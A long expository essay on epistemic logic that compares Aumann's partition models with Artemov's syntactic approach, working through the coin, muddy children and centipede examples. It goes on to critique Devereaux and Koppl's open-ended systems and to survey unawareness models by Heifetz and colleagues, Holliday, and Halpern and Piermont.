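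Let s(n) be the number of the sentence we get by taking the formula with number n and writing n in place of its variable. Computing s(n) is mechanical, so arithmetic can express s. The formula "not Know(s(v))", where v is a variable, has some number a. Let L be the sentence "not Know(s(a))". We get L by writing a in place of v in the formula with number a, so the number of L is s(a). We can therefore prove in arithmetic that L is true if and only if Ann does not know L.

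Three assumptions are enough to produce a contradiction. The first is that if Ann knows L, then L is true. The second is that Ann knows the first assumption. The third is that she knows whatever follows from what she knows together with arithmetic.

The reasoning is the same as for the informal sentence. The first assumption and arithmetic imply that Ann does not know L, which is what L states. The other two assumptions imply that she can draw this conclusion herself, so she knows L after all.

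Provability in T is a predicate of code numbers and meets the last assumption. It avoids contradiction because T does not prove the relevant instance of the truth axiom, so Ann does not know that instance. Anyone who treats knowledge as a predicate of this kind also has to give up one of the three assumptions.

Aumann's k_i is an operator rather than a predicate. It attaches to a formula and yields a longer formula, so it has no place for a code number and no variable to substitute one for. Nor can a formula happen to be equivalent to the statement that it is not known. The event E of such a formula would have to satisfy E = not K(E). By truth, K(E) lies inside E and hence inside not K(E), so K(E) is empty and E is the set of all states, Ω. But K(Ω) = Ω by necessitation, which contradicts K(E) being empty. The argument works for any partition model, including one whose states settle every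 question of arithmetic, so arithmetic causes no contradiction of this kind as long as knowledge remains an operator.

When knowledge is expressed by operators such as k_Ann and k_Bob, some ordinary claims have no formula. "Ann knows something that Bob doesn't" generalizes over everything that can be known, but the operators only let us state this for one formula at a time. Using operators also doesn't avoid the result about listing, because that result relies on the S5 axioms for formulas, not on self-reference.

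### The five answers

In the table, the language has numbered letters and finitely many people, at least two.

| | Recursively enumerable? | Decidable? | Assumed, proved or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formulas | Yes | Yes | Aumann assumes only that they are countable, for convenience; the rest follows from numbering the letters |
| The tautologies of S5_n | Yes | Yes | Proved, from finite counterexamples |
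| The set of all states | No | No | False, because there is a continuum of them |
| The formulas in one state | Only if decidable | For countably many states | Not assumed, and false for most states |
| What one person knows at a state | Only if decidable | For countably many of the person's cells | Not assumed, and false for most cells |

None of these difficulties arises in a finite model that someone has written out in full, such as the coin model and most of the models that economists use in examples. We can list the states, and we can decide any formula at any state by evaluating its subformulas from the shortest up. This takes time at most proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the model, counting both its states and the pairs of states that share a cell. To find out whether Bob knows something, we check whether it is true at every state in his cell. The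 model has to be explicit, though. If the states are chess positions and x means that White can force a win, the model is finite, but even x may be too hard to evaluate.

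## Describing a situation by sentences instead of a single model (2015–2022)

A small model is easy to work with once we have it, but most problems start as a description in words, and somebody has to choose the model. By the completeness theorem, a formula follows from a description exactly when it is true wherever the description is true, in every model. The logician Sergei Artemov objects that people usually pick one natural-looking model, treat it as if it were the description, and appeal to the equivalence of the syntactic and semantic approaches to justify this. Artemov (2022), in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, proposes that the sentences themselves should define the situation, and that we should count a formula as true of it only if all their models agree. (Philosophers call this kind of rule supervaluation.)

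Artemov had presented the idea in a lecture, *Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2014). Aumann suggested the name, having noticed that we describe games in sentences but analyze them with partitions. Artemov concedes that most epistemic logicians already knew that a description can have many models, but he complains that they kept using only one.

### What the two-state coin model adds

Artemov's main example is the coin with less detail than usual. It has landed heads up, Ann sees it, and Bob doesn't. In formulas, the description is h, k_Ann h and not k_Bob h. Students normally formalize it with the two-state model, taking heads as the true state. But two more formulas are true there:

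- k_Ann not k_Bob h
- k_Bob(k_Ann h or k_Ann not h)

Neither follows from the description. The secret peek is a counterexample to the first. If Bob didn't peek but Ann thinks he might have, the description is true, but she doesn't know that he is ignorant. The second fails if Bob was out of the room and can't tell whether Ann has looked. The description is still true, but he doesn't know that she knows how the coin fell.

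Suppose we add that Bob saw Ann look, and that she knows he saw her. Then the second formula follows, but the first still doesn't, because Ann may suspect that Bob peeked afterwards. If we also add that she knows he didn't, we can still ask whether Bob knows that she knows this, and so on. The two-state model fixes the answers to all of these questions.

### Exact models

Let D be a finite or infinite description. As in Aumann's proofs, a formula follows from D if we can deduce it from D's members and the tautologies without further use of necessitation. An exact model of D consists of a model and a state in it at which a formula is true exactly when it follows from D.

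D only has to be true at that one state. If we required it to be true throughout the model, some sensible descriptions would have no model. For example, "the coin shows heads and Bob doesn't know it" cannot be true at every state, because there would then be no tails state for Bob to confuse with the true one.

A description D is deductively complete if, for every formula f, either f or "not f" follows from D. Artemov proves (Theorem 4.3) that a consistent description has an exact model if and only if it is deductively complete.

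1. Suppose D has an exact model. At any state, one of f and "not f" is true. Since the model is exact, whichever is true follows from D, so D is deductively complete.
2. Suppose instead that D is consistent and deductively complete. Let ω be the list of everything that follows from D. It contains all tautologies and is closed under deduction. It is coherent because D is consistent, and complete by assumption. So ω is a state of the canonical model.
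3. The formulas true at ω in the canonical model are those on its list, which are the ones that follow from D. The canonical model with the state ω is therefore an exact model of D.

A description D has an exact model when exactly one state of the canonical model contains it. If neither a sentence f nor "not f" follows from D, we can consistently add either one to D, and the two extended descriptions belong to different states. For example, with one person and one letter x, the description k x is complete because only one of the four states contains it, but x is incomplete because two states contain it.

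### Assumptions that nobody may know

Artemov works through three descriptions with two people and a single letter m. The first two are incomplete.

The first is m itself. In ordinary propositional logic, m would be complete, since it determines the truth of every formula whose only letter is m. But m does not determine whether Ann knows m.

The second is "Ann and Bob both know m". This leaves open whether Ann knows that Bob knows m. She does if they uncovered the coin together, but not if he peeked secretly.

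The third description, "m is common knowledge", is complete. It is an infinite list containing m and every formula we can make by putting a string of k_Ann's and k_Bob's in front of m.

The proof applies necessitation to the description. As we saw with the coin, this is not valid in general, because a description may contain facts that the people in the situation don't know.

Some descriptions allow necessitation. By Artemov's Proposition 3.2, necessitation is valid for the consequences of a description D exactly when D entails that all its sentences are common knowledge.

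- Suppose necessitation is valid for D, and let f be a member. Then k_Ann f follows, hence k_Bob k_Ann f, and so on for every string of operators. These formulas together express that f is common knowledge.
- Suppose the common knowledge of every member follows from D. Take any derivation from D and put k_i in front of each line. If the line was a tautology, the new line is one too. If it was a member of D, the new line follows by assumption. If it came from f and "if f then g", the new line follows by distribution. So whenever f follows from D, k_i f does too.

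The third description passes this test, because putting another operator in front of any member gives another member. We can now show that it settles every formula, working up from the shortest. It settles m, which is on the list. If it settles f and g, it also settles "not f" and "f or g". It settles k_i f as well, because if f follows, then k_i f follows by necessitation, and if "not f" follows, then "not k_i f" follows by the truth axiom. The exact model has one state, where m is true.

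Completeness depends on the language, though. If we add a letter q for "it is raining", common knowledge of m no longer settles everything.

Artemov calls complete descriptions exceptions on intuitive grounds, but for two or more people we can prove that no consistent finite description is complete. Such a description amounts to a single formula f, which is true at some state of a finite model. In any finite model, some consistent formula is false at every state, so its negation is common knowledge even though it isn't a tautology. But f is also true at some state of Simon's infinite chain of linked models, where only tautologies are common knowledge. Because these two states differ in what is common knowledge, at least two states of the canonical model contain f. So adding finitely many details to the story about the coin can never single out the two-state model.

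### The muddy children

The muddy children puzzle is a common example whose description does justify the usual model. In the version with two children, Ann and Bob, a means that Ann is muddy and b means that Bob is. Artemov formalizes the situation before their father speaks as common knowledge that each child knows whether the other is muddy and that neither knows whether they are muddy themselves. The standard model has four states, one for each combination of a and b. Each cell of Ann's partition contains the two states that agree on b, and each cell of Bob's contains the two that agree on a.

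By Theorem 5.1 in Artemov's paper, this model is exact once we add who is actually muddy. Let C be the commonly known conditions. We have to show that C and the facts at a state settle every formula the way the model does. Only formulas beginning with k_i need an argument. Take k_Ann f at the state where both are muddy, and assume the claim holds for f. Ann's cell also contains the state where only Bob is muddy.

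1. If k_Ann f is true in the model, f is true at both states. So "if b then f" follows from C. By Proposition 3.2, it also follows that Ann knows this. When b is true she knows b, so she knows f.
2. If k_Ann f is false because f is false where both are muddy, "not k_Ann f" follows by the truth axiom.
3. If k_Ann f is false because f is false where only Bob is muddy, then "if b, then if f then a" follows from C, and Ann knows it. When b is true, she would therefore know a if she knew f. By C she doesn't know a, so she doesn't know f.

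The same reasoning applies to the other states and to larger groups. A similar proof shows that the two-state coin model is exact if we start with h and common knowledge that Ann knows whether h is true and Bob doesn't.

We then solve the puzzle by deleting states. When the father announces that at least one child is muddy, we delete the state with no mud. When nobody raises a hand, we delete the two states with one muddy child, and both children then know that they are muddy. Artemov's theorem justifies only the starting model. In Artemov's view, someone who assumes that model without justifying it has solved a different puzzle, about robots programmed to reason with it.

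The children can get by with much less than common knowledge. Cheng and Wang (2015), in *Reasoning about others' knowledge*, derive the answer for two children in the S5 system. Let r mean that Bob raised his hand in the first round. The derivation needs four premises:

- k_Ann(if k_Bob b, then r)
- k_Ann not r
- k_Ann k_Bob(a or b)
- k_Ann(if not a, then k_Bob not a)

From the first two premises, Ann knows that Bob doesn't know he is muddy. From the third, she knows that he would know he was muddy if he knew she was clean. So she knows that he doesn't know she is clean. But by the fourth premise, if she were clean, he would know it, so she is muddy. The premises are finite and therefore incomplete, and they involve at most two levels of knowledge. The usual model gives the right answer here because the conclusion holds in every model of the premises, whether or not the usual model is exact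 for the children's whole situation.

Artemov also gives a variant in which the father announces exactly how many children are muddy, say k. A child who sees k muddy foreheads concludes that their own is clean, and one who sees k − 1 concludes that it is muddy. If the announcement and the fact that the children see one another are common knowledge, it becomes common knowledge that every child knows whether their own forehead is muddy. This time the story leaves open whether the children already knew this before the announcement, perhaps from a mirror. By Theorem 4.3, no single model exactly fits the situation before the announcement.

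The variant is a weaker objection to using a single model than it seems. With two muddy children, a public announcement that both are muddy leaves only one possibility, whichever model of the earlier situation we chose. We do have to show that the choice doesn't matter, but in this case the argument is short.

### A game with few assumptions about knowledge

Artemov's game is a short version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop.

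| Who stops | Ann receives | Bob receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at her first turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 |
| Ann, at her second turn | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody | 3 | 6 |

Both players are rational and risk-averse, but neither needs to know that the other is. Ann would stop at her second turn, since 4 is better than 3. By the truth axiom, nobody knows anything false, so Bob can't rule out that she would stop. If he continued, he might get 3 instead of 4, so he would stop. For the same reason, Ann can't rule out that Bob would stop. If she continued at her first turn, she might get 1 instead of 2, so she stops at once.

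"Risk-averse" must mean something stronger here than it usually does in economics. A moderately cautious Bob would take the chance of getting 6 if he thought Ann would probably continue. The argument works only for players who refuse any move that might leave them worse off.

The description doesn't settle whether Bob knows that Ann would stop at her second turn. Any partition model would settle this, so the description has no exact model, although the solution doesn't depend on whether Bob knows.

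### When a collection of states is a model

Artemov also objects that reading a partition model as an account of knowledge requires the people in it to have common knowledge of the model. In *Knowing the Model*, Artemov (2016) looks for a condition on formulas that captures this requirement. In any collection of states from the canonical model, one state is possible for Ann from another if everything she knows at the second is true at the first. The collection is *fully explanatory* if, at each of its states, Ann knows every formula that is true at all the states in the collection that are possible for her from there, and the same holds for everyone else. The lists of formulas agree with what we would compute from the cells only if the collection is fully explanatory.

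With one person and one letter x, the collection of all states that contain x fails this condition. One of its two states contains "not k x". The person there could confuse that state only with one where x is false, which is not in the collection. So x is true at every remaining possibility, yet the person doesn't know it. Of the fifteen nonempty collections of the four states, seven are fully explanatory, namely those that include both or neither of the two states where the person doesn't know whether x is true.

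Artemov proves that the collection of all states containing a description D is fully explanatory exactly when necessitation is valid for D, or equivalently, when D entails its own common knowledge. If f follows from D but k_i f does not, then f is true in every state in the collection, but some state contains "not k_i f". Conversely, if necessitation is valid for D, the proof that K_i and k_i agree still works with the consequences of D in place of the tautologies.

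This explains why the coin model includes a state that contradicts the description. The coin shows heads at every state that fits the description, but Bob doesn't know that it shows heads. A partition model must include a tails state only because he cannot rule out tails.

The paper's informal summary identifies the usual models with those that are common knowledge among the people in them, which goes further than the theorem. As Artemov notes, the full canonical model is fully explanatory for another reason. It contains every consistent state, so it has a counterexample wherever somebody is ignorant. *How canonical is the canonical model?* shows that many partitions of that model fit the same formulas, so a condition on formulas cannot ensure that anyone knows which partition is right.

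Artemov hopes that collections that are not fully explanatory can represent people who don't know the whole model. Suppose Bob is about to toss a coin, and the stakes are so high that Ann should buy insurance before she plays. She has never thought about the stakes. In an ordinary model, we can represent her ignorance only by adding states where the stakes are low. Ann doesn't have these states in mind. Artemov adds them to work out what is true at the other states, and then removes them.

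I doubt this captures unawareness. The remaining lists still obey negative introspection, so Ann knows that she doesn't know the stakes are high, which is hard to reconcile with her never having thought about them. The method better fits another of Artemov's examples, in which a person knows the axioms of arithmetic but not some theorem whose proof nobody has found. No structure satisfies the axioms but not the theorem, so a state where the theorem is false can only be a technical device. After removing such states, we can say that the theorem is true at every remaining state and that the person still doesn't know it.

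In a later talk abstract, *Rebuilding Epistemic Logic*, Artemov compares the confusion of descriptions with models to the state of mathematical logic before Gödel. He proposes "hypertheories" as a format for partial descriptions and uses these more general collections of states as their semantics. Savić and Studer's *Public Announcements for Epistemic Models and Hypertheories* (2019) extends this framework to public announcements and proves soundness and completeness for it.

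### Halpern's reasons for keeping a language

Halpern defends formulas on more pragmatic grounds. A formula lets us identify the same claim in different models. It also lets us state a property when we have no model in mind, or have one we can't specify completely. For example, we can ask whether "if Ann is rational, then she knows that she is rational" is true at every state of every model.

Formulas also allow for ambiguity, unlike events, which have no wording to interpret differently. Ann and Bob may disagree about which things count as red, and we can represent this by letting the same letter stand for a different event for each of them.

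Another reason to use formulas is that they are built from parts, so we can prove something about all of them by starting with the letters and working upwards, as in the proofs above. Halpern points out that economists already do this. In a 1997 paper, Dieter Balkenborg and Eyal Winter defined "epistemic expressions" that yield an event in each model, and some of the proofs in such work use induction on the structure of the expressions. Halpern suggests that these economists have been using syntax without realizing it, and compares them to Molière's Monsieur Jourdain, who discovers that he has been speaking prose all his life.

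A modeler who uses formulas has to choose a language, however, and the choice can affect how easy a result is to state. Yossi Feinberg showed that, roughly, a finite model has a common prior if and only if there is no bet that Ann and Bob both expect to win. Feinberg's language had formulas for "Ann's probability for f is at least a" but none for expected winnings, so it took a lot of work to express this condition. Halpern would use a richer language for this result. In other cases a weaker language is better, because it is often easier to reason in and leaves out distinctions that don't matter to the problem.

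In an earlier paper, Halpern had argued the opposite, that logicians should more often work directly with events instead of formulas. The 2015 paper endorses both arguments.

### Why a single model often works

A single model, even an inexact one, can show that a formula doesn't follow from a description, as with both coin formulas. To show that a formula does follow, we need a derivation, an argument about all the models, or a proof that the chosen model is exact.

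Many results in economics are already arguments about all models. Aumann's agreement theorem applies to any partitions and any common prior, so it holds in every partition model that meets its hypotheses. A modeler who combines such theorems with facts from the description will not go wrong by picking one model over another.

Artemov offers a similar explanation of why single models usually give correct answers. People try not to use features of the model that the description doesn't support, much as we learn not to assume that a triangle is isosceles because it looks that way in the diagram. This seems right, and none of the examples in Artemov's paper is a published result that turned out to be false because somebody chose the wrong model. But an unsupported assumption about what Bob knows about Ann's knowledge is harder to notice than one about the shape of a triangle.

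Even when an exact model exists, it may be too big to write out. For twenty muddy children, the model has more than a million states, while the description consists of 400 conditions that are common knowledge. Artemov reports that the natural description of any poker deal is also complete, but with four players the hands can be dealt in more than 10^24 ways. Poker players reason instead from the rules and the cards they can see.

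An economist can also avoid the problem by presenting the model itself as the situation, without claiming that it represents some prior description. The two-state coin model is then unobjectionable, but it applies to an actual Ann and Bob only if it is common knowledge between them that she has looked at the coin and he has not.

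## The objection from systems that generate new possibilities (2024–2026)

Every partition model starts with a fixed set of concepts. Ann may not know whether it is raining, but if the language has a letter for rain, she has the concept. In *The Use of Knowledge in Open-Ended Systems* (2024), the economists Abigail Devereaux and Roger Koppl argue that such models do not suit an economy in which people keep inventing things that nobody had a word for.

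They object that models built from sentences don't explain where people get the power to tell states apart, which they call decidability, or an orderly list of everything that could happen, which they call recursive enumerability. They summarize the standard model in five assumptions: consistency, coherence, completeness, knowledge of all tautologies, and knowledge of one another's partitions.

The two technical terms don't fit Aumann's model, which assumes only that the formulas are countable and has mostly undecidable states. Devereaux and Koppl also treat his tautologies as the basic vocabulary of a complete theory of the universe. But the set of tautologies is incomplete, unlike Aumann's states, because it contains neither "the coin shows heads" nor its negation. Someone can therefore know every tautology without knowing how the coin landed.

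### A vocabulary for each person and date

In Devereaux and Koppl's alternative, each person has a vocabulary, a theory and a model of that theory at each date. A new date begins when somebody meets facts that contradict their theory or that it has no words for. A system is open-ended for a person if every date brings at least one new word. Devereaux and Koppl call the person's next vocabulary, theory and model the "adjacent possible", a term from the biologist Stuart Kauffman.

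Between these revisions, people reason much as they do in Aumann's model. They believe their own theory is consistent and complete, and they know all the tautologies in their own vocabulary. But the full theory of the universe contains words they lack, so necessitation fails for its tautologies. Devereaux and Koppl also drop the truth axiom, so what they call knowledge is closer to belief.

They illustrate the idea with a tick that feeds on a tiger. The tick waits on a tall blade of grass and drops when it smells butyric acid, a sign that a mammal is near. Neither animal knows what the other is, even though the tiger scratches at the bite.

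Their main conclusions are:

- Nobody inside an open-ended system can have its complete and correct theory.
- Common knowledge is generally impossible.
- People can agree to disagree.
- Random, heuristic or aesthetic search can produce as much knowledge as logical search.

Devereaux and Koppl infer that people need markets, laws, religions and other institutions partly because these supply the shared outlook that standard models take for granted. A related journal article, *Creative evolution in economics* (Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman 2024), also starts from possibilities that nobody can list in advance.

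### Undecidability comes from arithmetic

The first conclusion follows easily. If describing the world takes infinitely many words and Ann has only finitely many at each date, she never has them all. She also can't deduce the facts about a new word from her old theory. Let q be a new letter, and take any model of the old theory. We can make q true at every state or false at every state without changing whether any old sentence is true, so the old theory implies neither q nor "not q". Ann may still find out whether q is true by observation.

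Devereaux and Koppl also claim that the full theory is undecidable for anyone inside the system. They rely on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which requires a language that can express arithmetic. Propositional S5_n cannot express arithmetic, and its tautologies are decidable. They remain decidable if we add a new letter at every date, because the same procedure works however many letters a formula contains. Arithmetic is undecidable even if its vocabulary never grows, so undecidability does not depend on new possibilities as such.

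Several of the proofs also fail as written.

1. Definition 14 calls a theory decidable if its valid sentences are recursively enumerable. By this definition the theorems of arithmetic would be decidable, since a program can list them. The mistake is harmless for complete theories, where listing and deciding coincide, but not for incomplete ones. Corollary 5 supposes that an algorithm builds the full theory, which makes the theory recursively enumerable, and concludes that it is undecidable. By Definition 14 it would be decidable.
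2. Proposition 8 concerns an algorithm that settles open questions one at a time. Its proof relies on a sentence f for which the person's theory does not prove "f or not f". Classical logic proves "f or not f" for every f, so Devereaux and Koppl presumably mean that the theory proves neither f nor "not f".
3. The same proof infers that some sentence always stays undecided because the algorithm never halts. But an algorithm that runs forever may still get to every sentence eventually. For example, it could declare the letters x1, x2, x3 and so on true in turn. It would never finish, yet it would settle any given formula of ordinary propositional logic as soon as it had dealt with that formula's letters.
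4. Devereaux and Koppl claim that a theory leaves uncountably many disjunctions undecided. A language with countably many symbols has only countably many sentences, so this is impossible. Their proof argues only that the number is not finite. There can, however, be uncountably many ways to settle all the open sentences.
5. They argue that knowledge is not ergodic, which roughly means that averaging it over time need not give the same result as averaging it over all possible states. What they average are sets of sentences, and they never define the average of such sets.

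Some of these mistakes are easy to fix. With the usual definition of decidability, Corollary 5 is a standard fact about consistent theories that contain arithmetic. The conclusion of Proposition 8 also holds for such theories, but for a different reason. An algorithm that settled every sentence consistently would decide a complete theory of arithmetic, which Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's theorem rules out.

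A more serious problem is the "decision procedure" by which each person marks the sentences in their vocabulary true or false. If the language contains arithmetic, Gödel's theorem rules out an algorithm for this, and if the procedure isn't an algorithm, we have no account of how people carry it out. Devereaux and Koppl compare it in a footnote to consulting the Delphic oracle, and concede that it hides the process by which people reach their verdicts. Their own model thus gives people an unexplained power to tell states apart, which was their complaint about the standard model.

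### Common knowledge between people with different words

The case against common knowledge rests on a conjecture that, in general, different people's knowledge differs at least in part. The only support for it is a sketch of a proof, in which Ann comes across a new concept and Bob doesn't, so their theories diverge unless he happens to revise his in the same way. This plausibly describes many people, but the conjecture has not been proved.

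Even if the conjecture is true, common knowledge need not fail. Suppose Ann knows that the coin on the table is a valuable mint error, and Bob has never heard of mint errors. They look at the coin together and see that it shows heads. That can be common knowledge between them, and only sentences about mint errors cannot be, because Bob can't think about mint errors. The proof that common knowledge is "generally impossible" ends with the weaker claim that there is no natural presumption of it, which is much easier to accept.

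The argument about disagreement has a different flaw. Devereaux and Koppl infer from the general absence of common knowledge that people can agree to disagree. But if people's probabilities are not common knowledge, they disagree without agreeing to disagree, which the agreement theorem allows. Challenging the theorem would require a case in which people's concepts differ but their probabilities are still common knowledge.

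Without these proofs, the objection is simpler and stronger. In Aumann's model, everyone has the same fixed vocabulary, each state settles every question in that vocabulary, and everyone knows all its tautologies. The model contains no account of how any of this came about. Economists had already built models that relax the assumptions about vocabulary, states and tautologies.

### One state space for each vocabulary

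According to Holliday, the model of unawareness that economists use most in applications comes from *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2005). An earlier model by Modica and Rustichini combined an "objective" space that uses the full vocabulary with a "subjective" space for each smaller vocabulary, but it covered only one person. With several people, Ann may also be unsure whether Bob has thought of something. *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade*, an earlier working paper by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2003), gives the details of the construction.

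Let h mean that the coin shows heads and e that it is a mint error. There are four possible vocabularies, and each has its own space. If we leave out what people know, the states are:

| Letters in the vocabulary | States |
|---|---|
| h and e | (h, e), (h, not e), (not h, e), (not h, not e) |
| h | (h), (not h) |
| e | (e), (not e) |
| none | one state with an empty description |

Each state in a richer space projects to its shortened version in a poorer one, so (h, e) projects to (h) and to (e). An event consists of some states from one space and all the states in richer spaces that project to them. "Heads" contains (h), (h, e) and (h, not e). Its negation consists of the other states in its original space and their extensions, which are (not h), (not h, e) and (not h, not e). The remaining three of the nine states belong to neither event, because they contain neither h nor not h.

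The states that a person considers possible must all lie in one space, which may be poorer than the space containing the true state. Suppose that at (h, e) Ann considers only (h, e) possible and Bob considers only (h) possible. Bob knows heads because the event "heads" contains (h). He does not know that the coin is a mint error, and he does not know that he doesn't know it, because both events concern mint errors, which (h) does not describe. He is therefore unaware of the mint error.

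Suppose that at (h), Ann and Bob both consider only (h) possible. Then every state we can reach from (h, e), by repeatedly moving to a state that Ann or Bob considers possible, is either (h, e) or (h). Both states belong to the event "heads", so heads is common knowledge at (h, e).

Heifetz and colleagues also require that the true state, expressed in the person's own vocabulary, be among the states the person considers possible. Further conditions ensure that the person considers the same states possible at every state in this set, and that projection never adds knowledge or awareness. The truth axiom and positive introspection follow, but negative introspection holds only for events the person is aware of. A person is aware of an event exactly when they know the trivial event in the same vocabulary. For example, Bob is unaware of mint errors exactly when he doesn't know that the coin either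 is or isn't a mint error.

This avoids the impossibility theorem about unawareness, which concerns models where Ω is the only trivial event. Here each vocabulary has its own trivial event, so Bob can know the one about heads without knowing the one about mint errors.

*Awareness Logic* (2020) describes the framework as syntax-free because it defines events without sentences. But *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* shows that the same model also arises naturally from sentences, when the states are maximally consistent sets of formulas in a suitable logic. In effect, this repeats Aumann's construction for each vocabulary, with a logic that allows for unawareness.

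### A trade that both sides want

In the example from Heifetz and colleagues' working paper, an owner may sell a firm worth 100 Taler. An innovation would add 10 to its value, and a lawsuit would subtract 10. The buyer has thought only of the innovation, and the owner only of the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the possibility they have thought of is real. Both possibilities are real, so the firm is still worth 100.

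At a price of 100, the buyer strictly prefers to buy, because she thinks the firm is worth 100 or 110. The owner strictly prefers to sell, because he thinks it is worth 100 or 90. The buyer believes that the owner, who has never thought of the innovation, values the firm at exactly 100, so she expects him to be indifferent, which counts as willing to trade. The owner reasons about her in the same way. When either considers what the other thinks about their own view, that reasoning includes neither the innovation nor the lawsuit, and the firm is worth 100. It is therefore common knowledge that both are willing to trade, although each strictly prefers to.

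Standard models with truth and both introspection axioms rule this out. The example comes closer to what Devereaux and Koppl wanted to show than their own argument does, and it works only because people with different vocabularies can have common knowledge.

The spaces can also naturally be read as people's own views of the situation. Belardinelli and colleagues contrast them with an older approach in which the modeler assigns each person a set of formulas they are aware of. In *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, they recommend reading that approach from an outside modeler's perspective.

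### States that leave questions open

Holliday keeps a single set of possibilities but allows some of them to be less specific than others. For Dr. Watson, who hears the dog if it barks but doesn't think about barking otherwise, there are three possibilities:

- b, in which the dog barks
- s, in which the dog is silent
- m, which leaves open whether it barks and which b and s both refine

A set of possibilities is an event only if it meets two conditions. If a possibility settles that the event obtains, all its refinements must settle this too. If a possibility doesn't settle that the event obtains, some refinement must settle that it does not obtain. For example, "the dog barks" is {b} and "the dog is silent" is {s}. Their disjunction is the whole set, including m, rather than just {b, s}, because every way of making m more specific leads to b or s.

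A second function gives the possibilities Watson is aware of. At b he is aware of all three, but at s he is aware only of m. To be aware of an event, he must be able to divide every possibility he is aware of according to whether the event obtains. At s he cannot divide m into barking and silence, so he is unaware of both. To know an event, he must be aware of it, and it must obtain at every possibility his information leaves open.

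Watson still knows the trivial event at s, although he is unaware of barking. This is possible because Holliday's model does not satisfy one assumption of the impossibility theorem, that nobody who is unaware of an event knows that they don't know it. The trivial event is also the event "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking", but Watson can know it without having thought about barking. Holliday compares this to a student who is aware of a number but not of every other number from which one could calculate it.

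Unlike the events of Heifetz and colleagues, Holliday's events obey the ordinary laws of propositional logic. In the coin example, "heads and a mint error" lies inside "heads", so "not heads" should lie inside "not both heads and a mint error". But in the system of Heifetz and colleagues, (not h) belongs to the first negation and not the second, because its vocabulary doesn't include mint errors. Anyone who wants to apply standard probability theory therefore has a reason to prefer Holliday's events, though the approach of Heifetz and colleagues makes it easier to see which concepts a person lacks.

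Holliday also proves that these models can represent any situation that satisfies a short list of axioms about awareness, knowledge and belief, which does not include negative introspection. In one example, a person can conceive of every finite sequence of coin tosses but not of any infinite one. In another, a player doesn't realize that her opponent has a third move. That model has 37 possibilities but 1,048,576 events, so specifying the possibilities is much easier than listing the events.

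### Knowing that a word is missing

In Devereaux and Koppl's account, people believe their theories are complete until something proves otherwise, but real people often know they are missing a concept. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont 2018) gives each state its own language and makes each person aware of some of the words in it. People know only sentences whose words they are aware of, and they know which words they are aware of. Everyone still has an information partition.

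The languages have to differ between states because a person may be aware of every word without knowing that she is. If all states had the same language, anyone who was aware of every word would know that she was. With different languages, she can consider possible a state whose language contains more words.

Halpern and Piermont's language can also express that some property exists without naming it. A buyer might know that a quantum computer is a computer with some special property, but have no word for the property. If there are two candidates and she wants only one of them, she can't state this in a contract. But suppose a company sells a model she knows to be of the unwanted kind. She can then use the model's name in place of the missing word, and ask for the right to return her computer if it turns out to be that model.

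Halpern and Piermont point out that contracts depend on common knowledge of the state space, and that this common knowledge generally fails when people are unaware of different things. This is a better version of Devereaux and Koppl's claim about common knowledge. The parties may have common knowledge of many facts and still be unable to agree on a list of everything that might happen.

Even so, they can often make themselves understood. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin 2025, revised April 2026) defines translations between two people's languages that give the best approximation the other language allows. It shows that these translations generally preserve some logical operations but not all. Suppose Ann distinguishes rain from snow and Bob has only the word "precipitation". If we translate each of her sentences as the strongest thing Bob can say that follows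 from it, "rain" becomes "precipitation". But "not rain" becomes a tautology rather than "no precipitation", since it might be snowing.

The models relax different assumptions:

| | Vocabulary | What a state settles | Tautologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | The same for everyone | Every question | Everyone knows them all |
| Heifetz and colleagues | One for each space, and a person may use a poorer one | Every question in its space's vocabulary | People know those in their own vocabulary |
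| Holliday | One set of events, and a person may be aware of only some | Possibly only some questions | Everyone knows the trivial event, but perhaps not every sentence that expresses it |
| Halpern and Piermont | One for each state, and a person may know only part of it | Every question in its own language | People know those whose words they are aware of |

None of these models explains how people acquire new concepts. The modeler lists all the vocabularies in advance, including the richest one. Devereaux and Koppl also assume a full theory of the universe, which they say only someone outside the system could have.

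A state is therefore complete only relative to the letters the modeler has chosen. In Aumann's model with one person and one letter x, there is exactly one state in which x is true and the person doesn't know it. If we add a second letter, twelve states fit this description. After an invention, an economist can add a letter for it and use the larger model to describe what people had been missing, but before the invention the economist may be missing that letter too.
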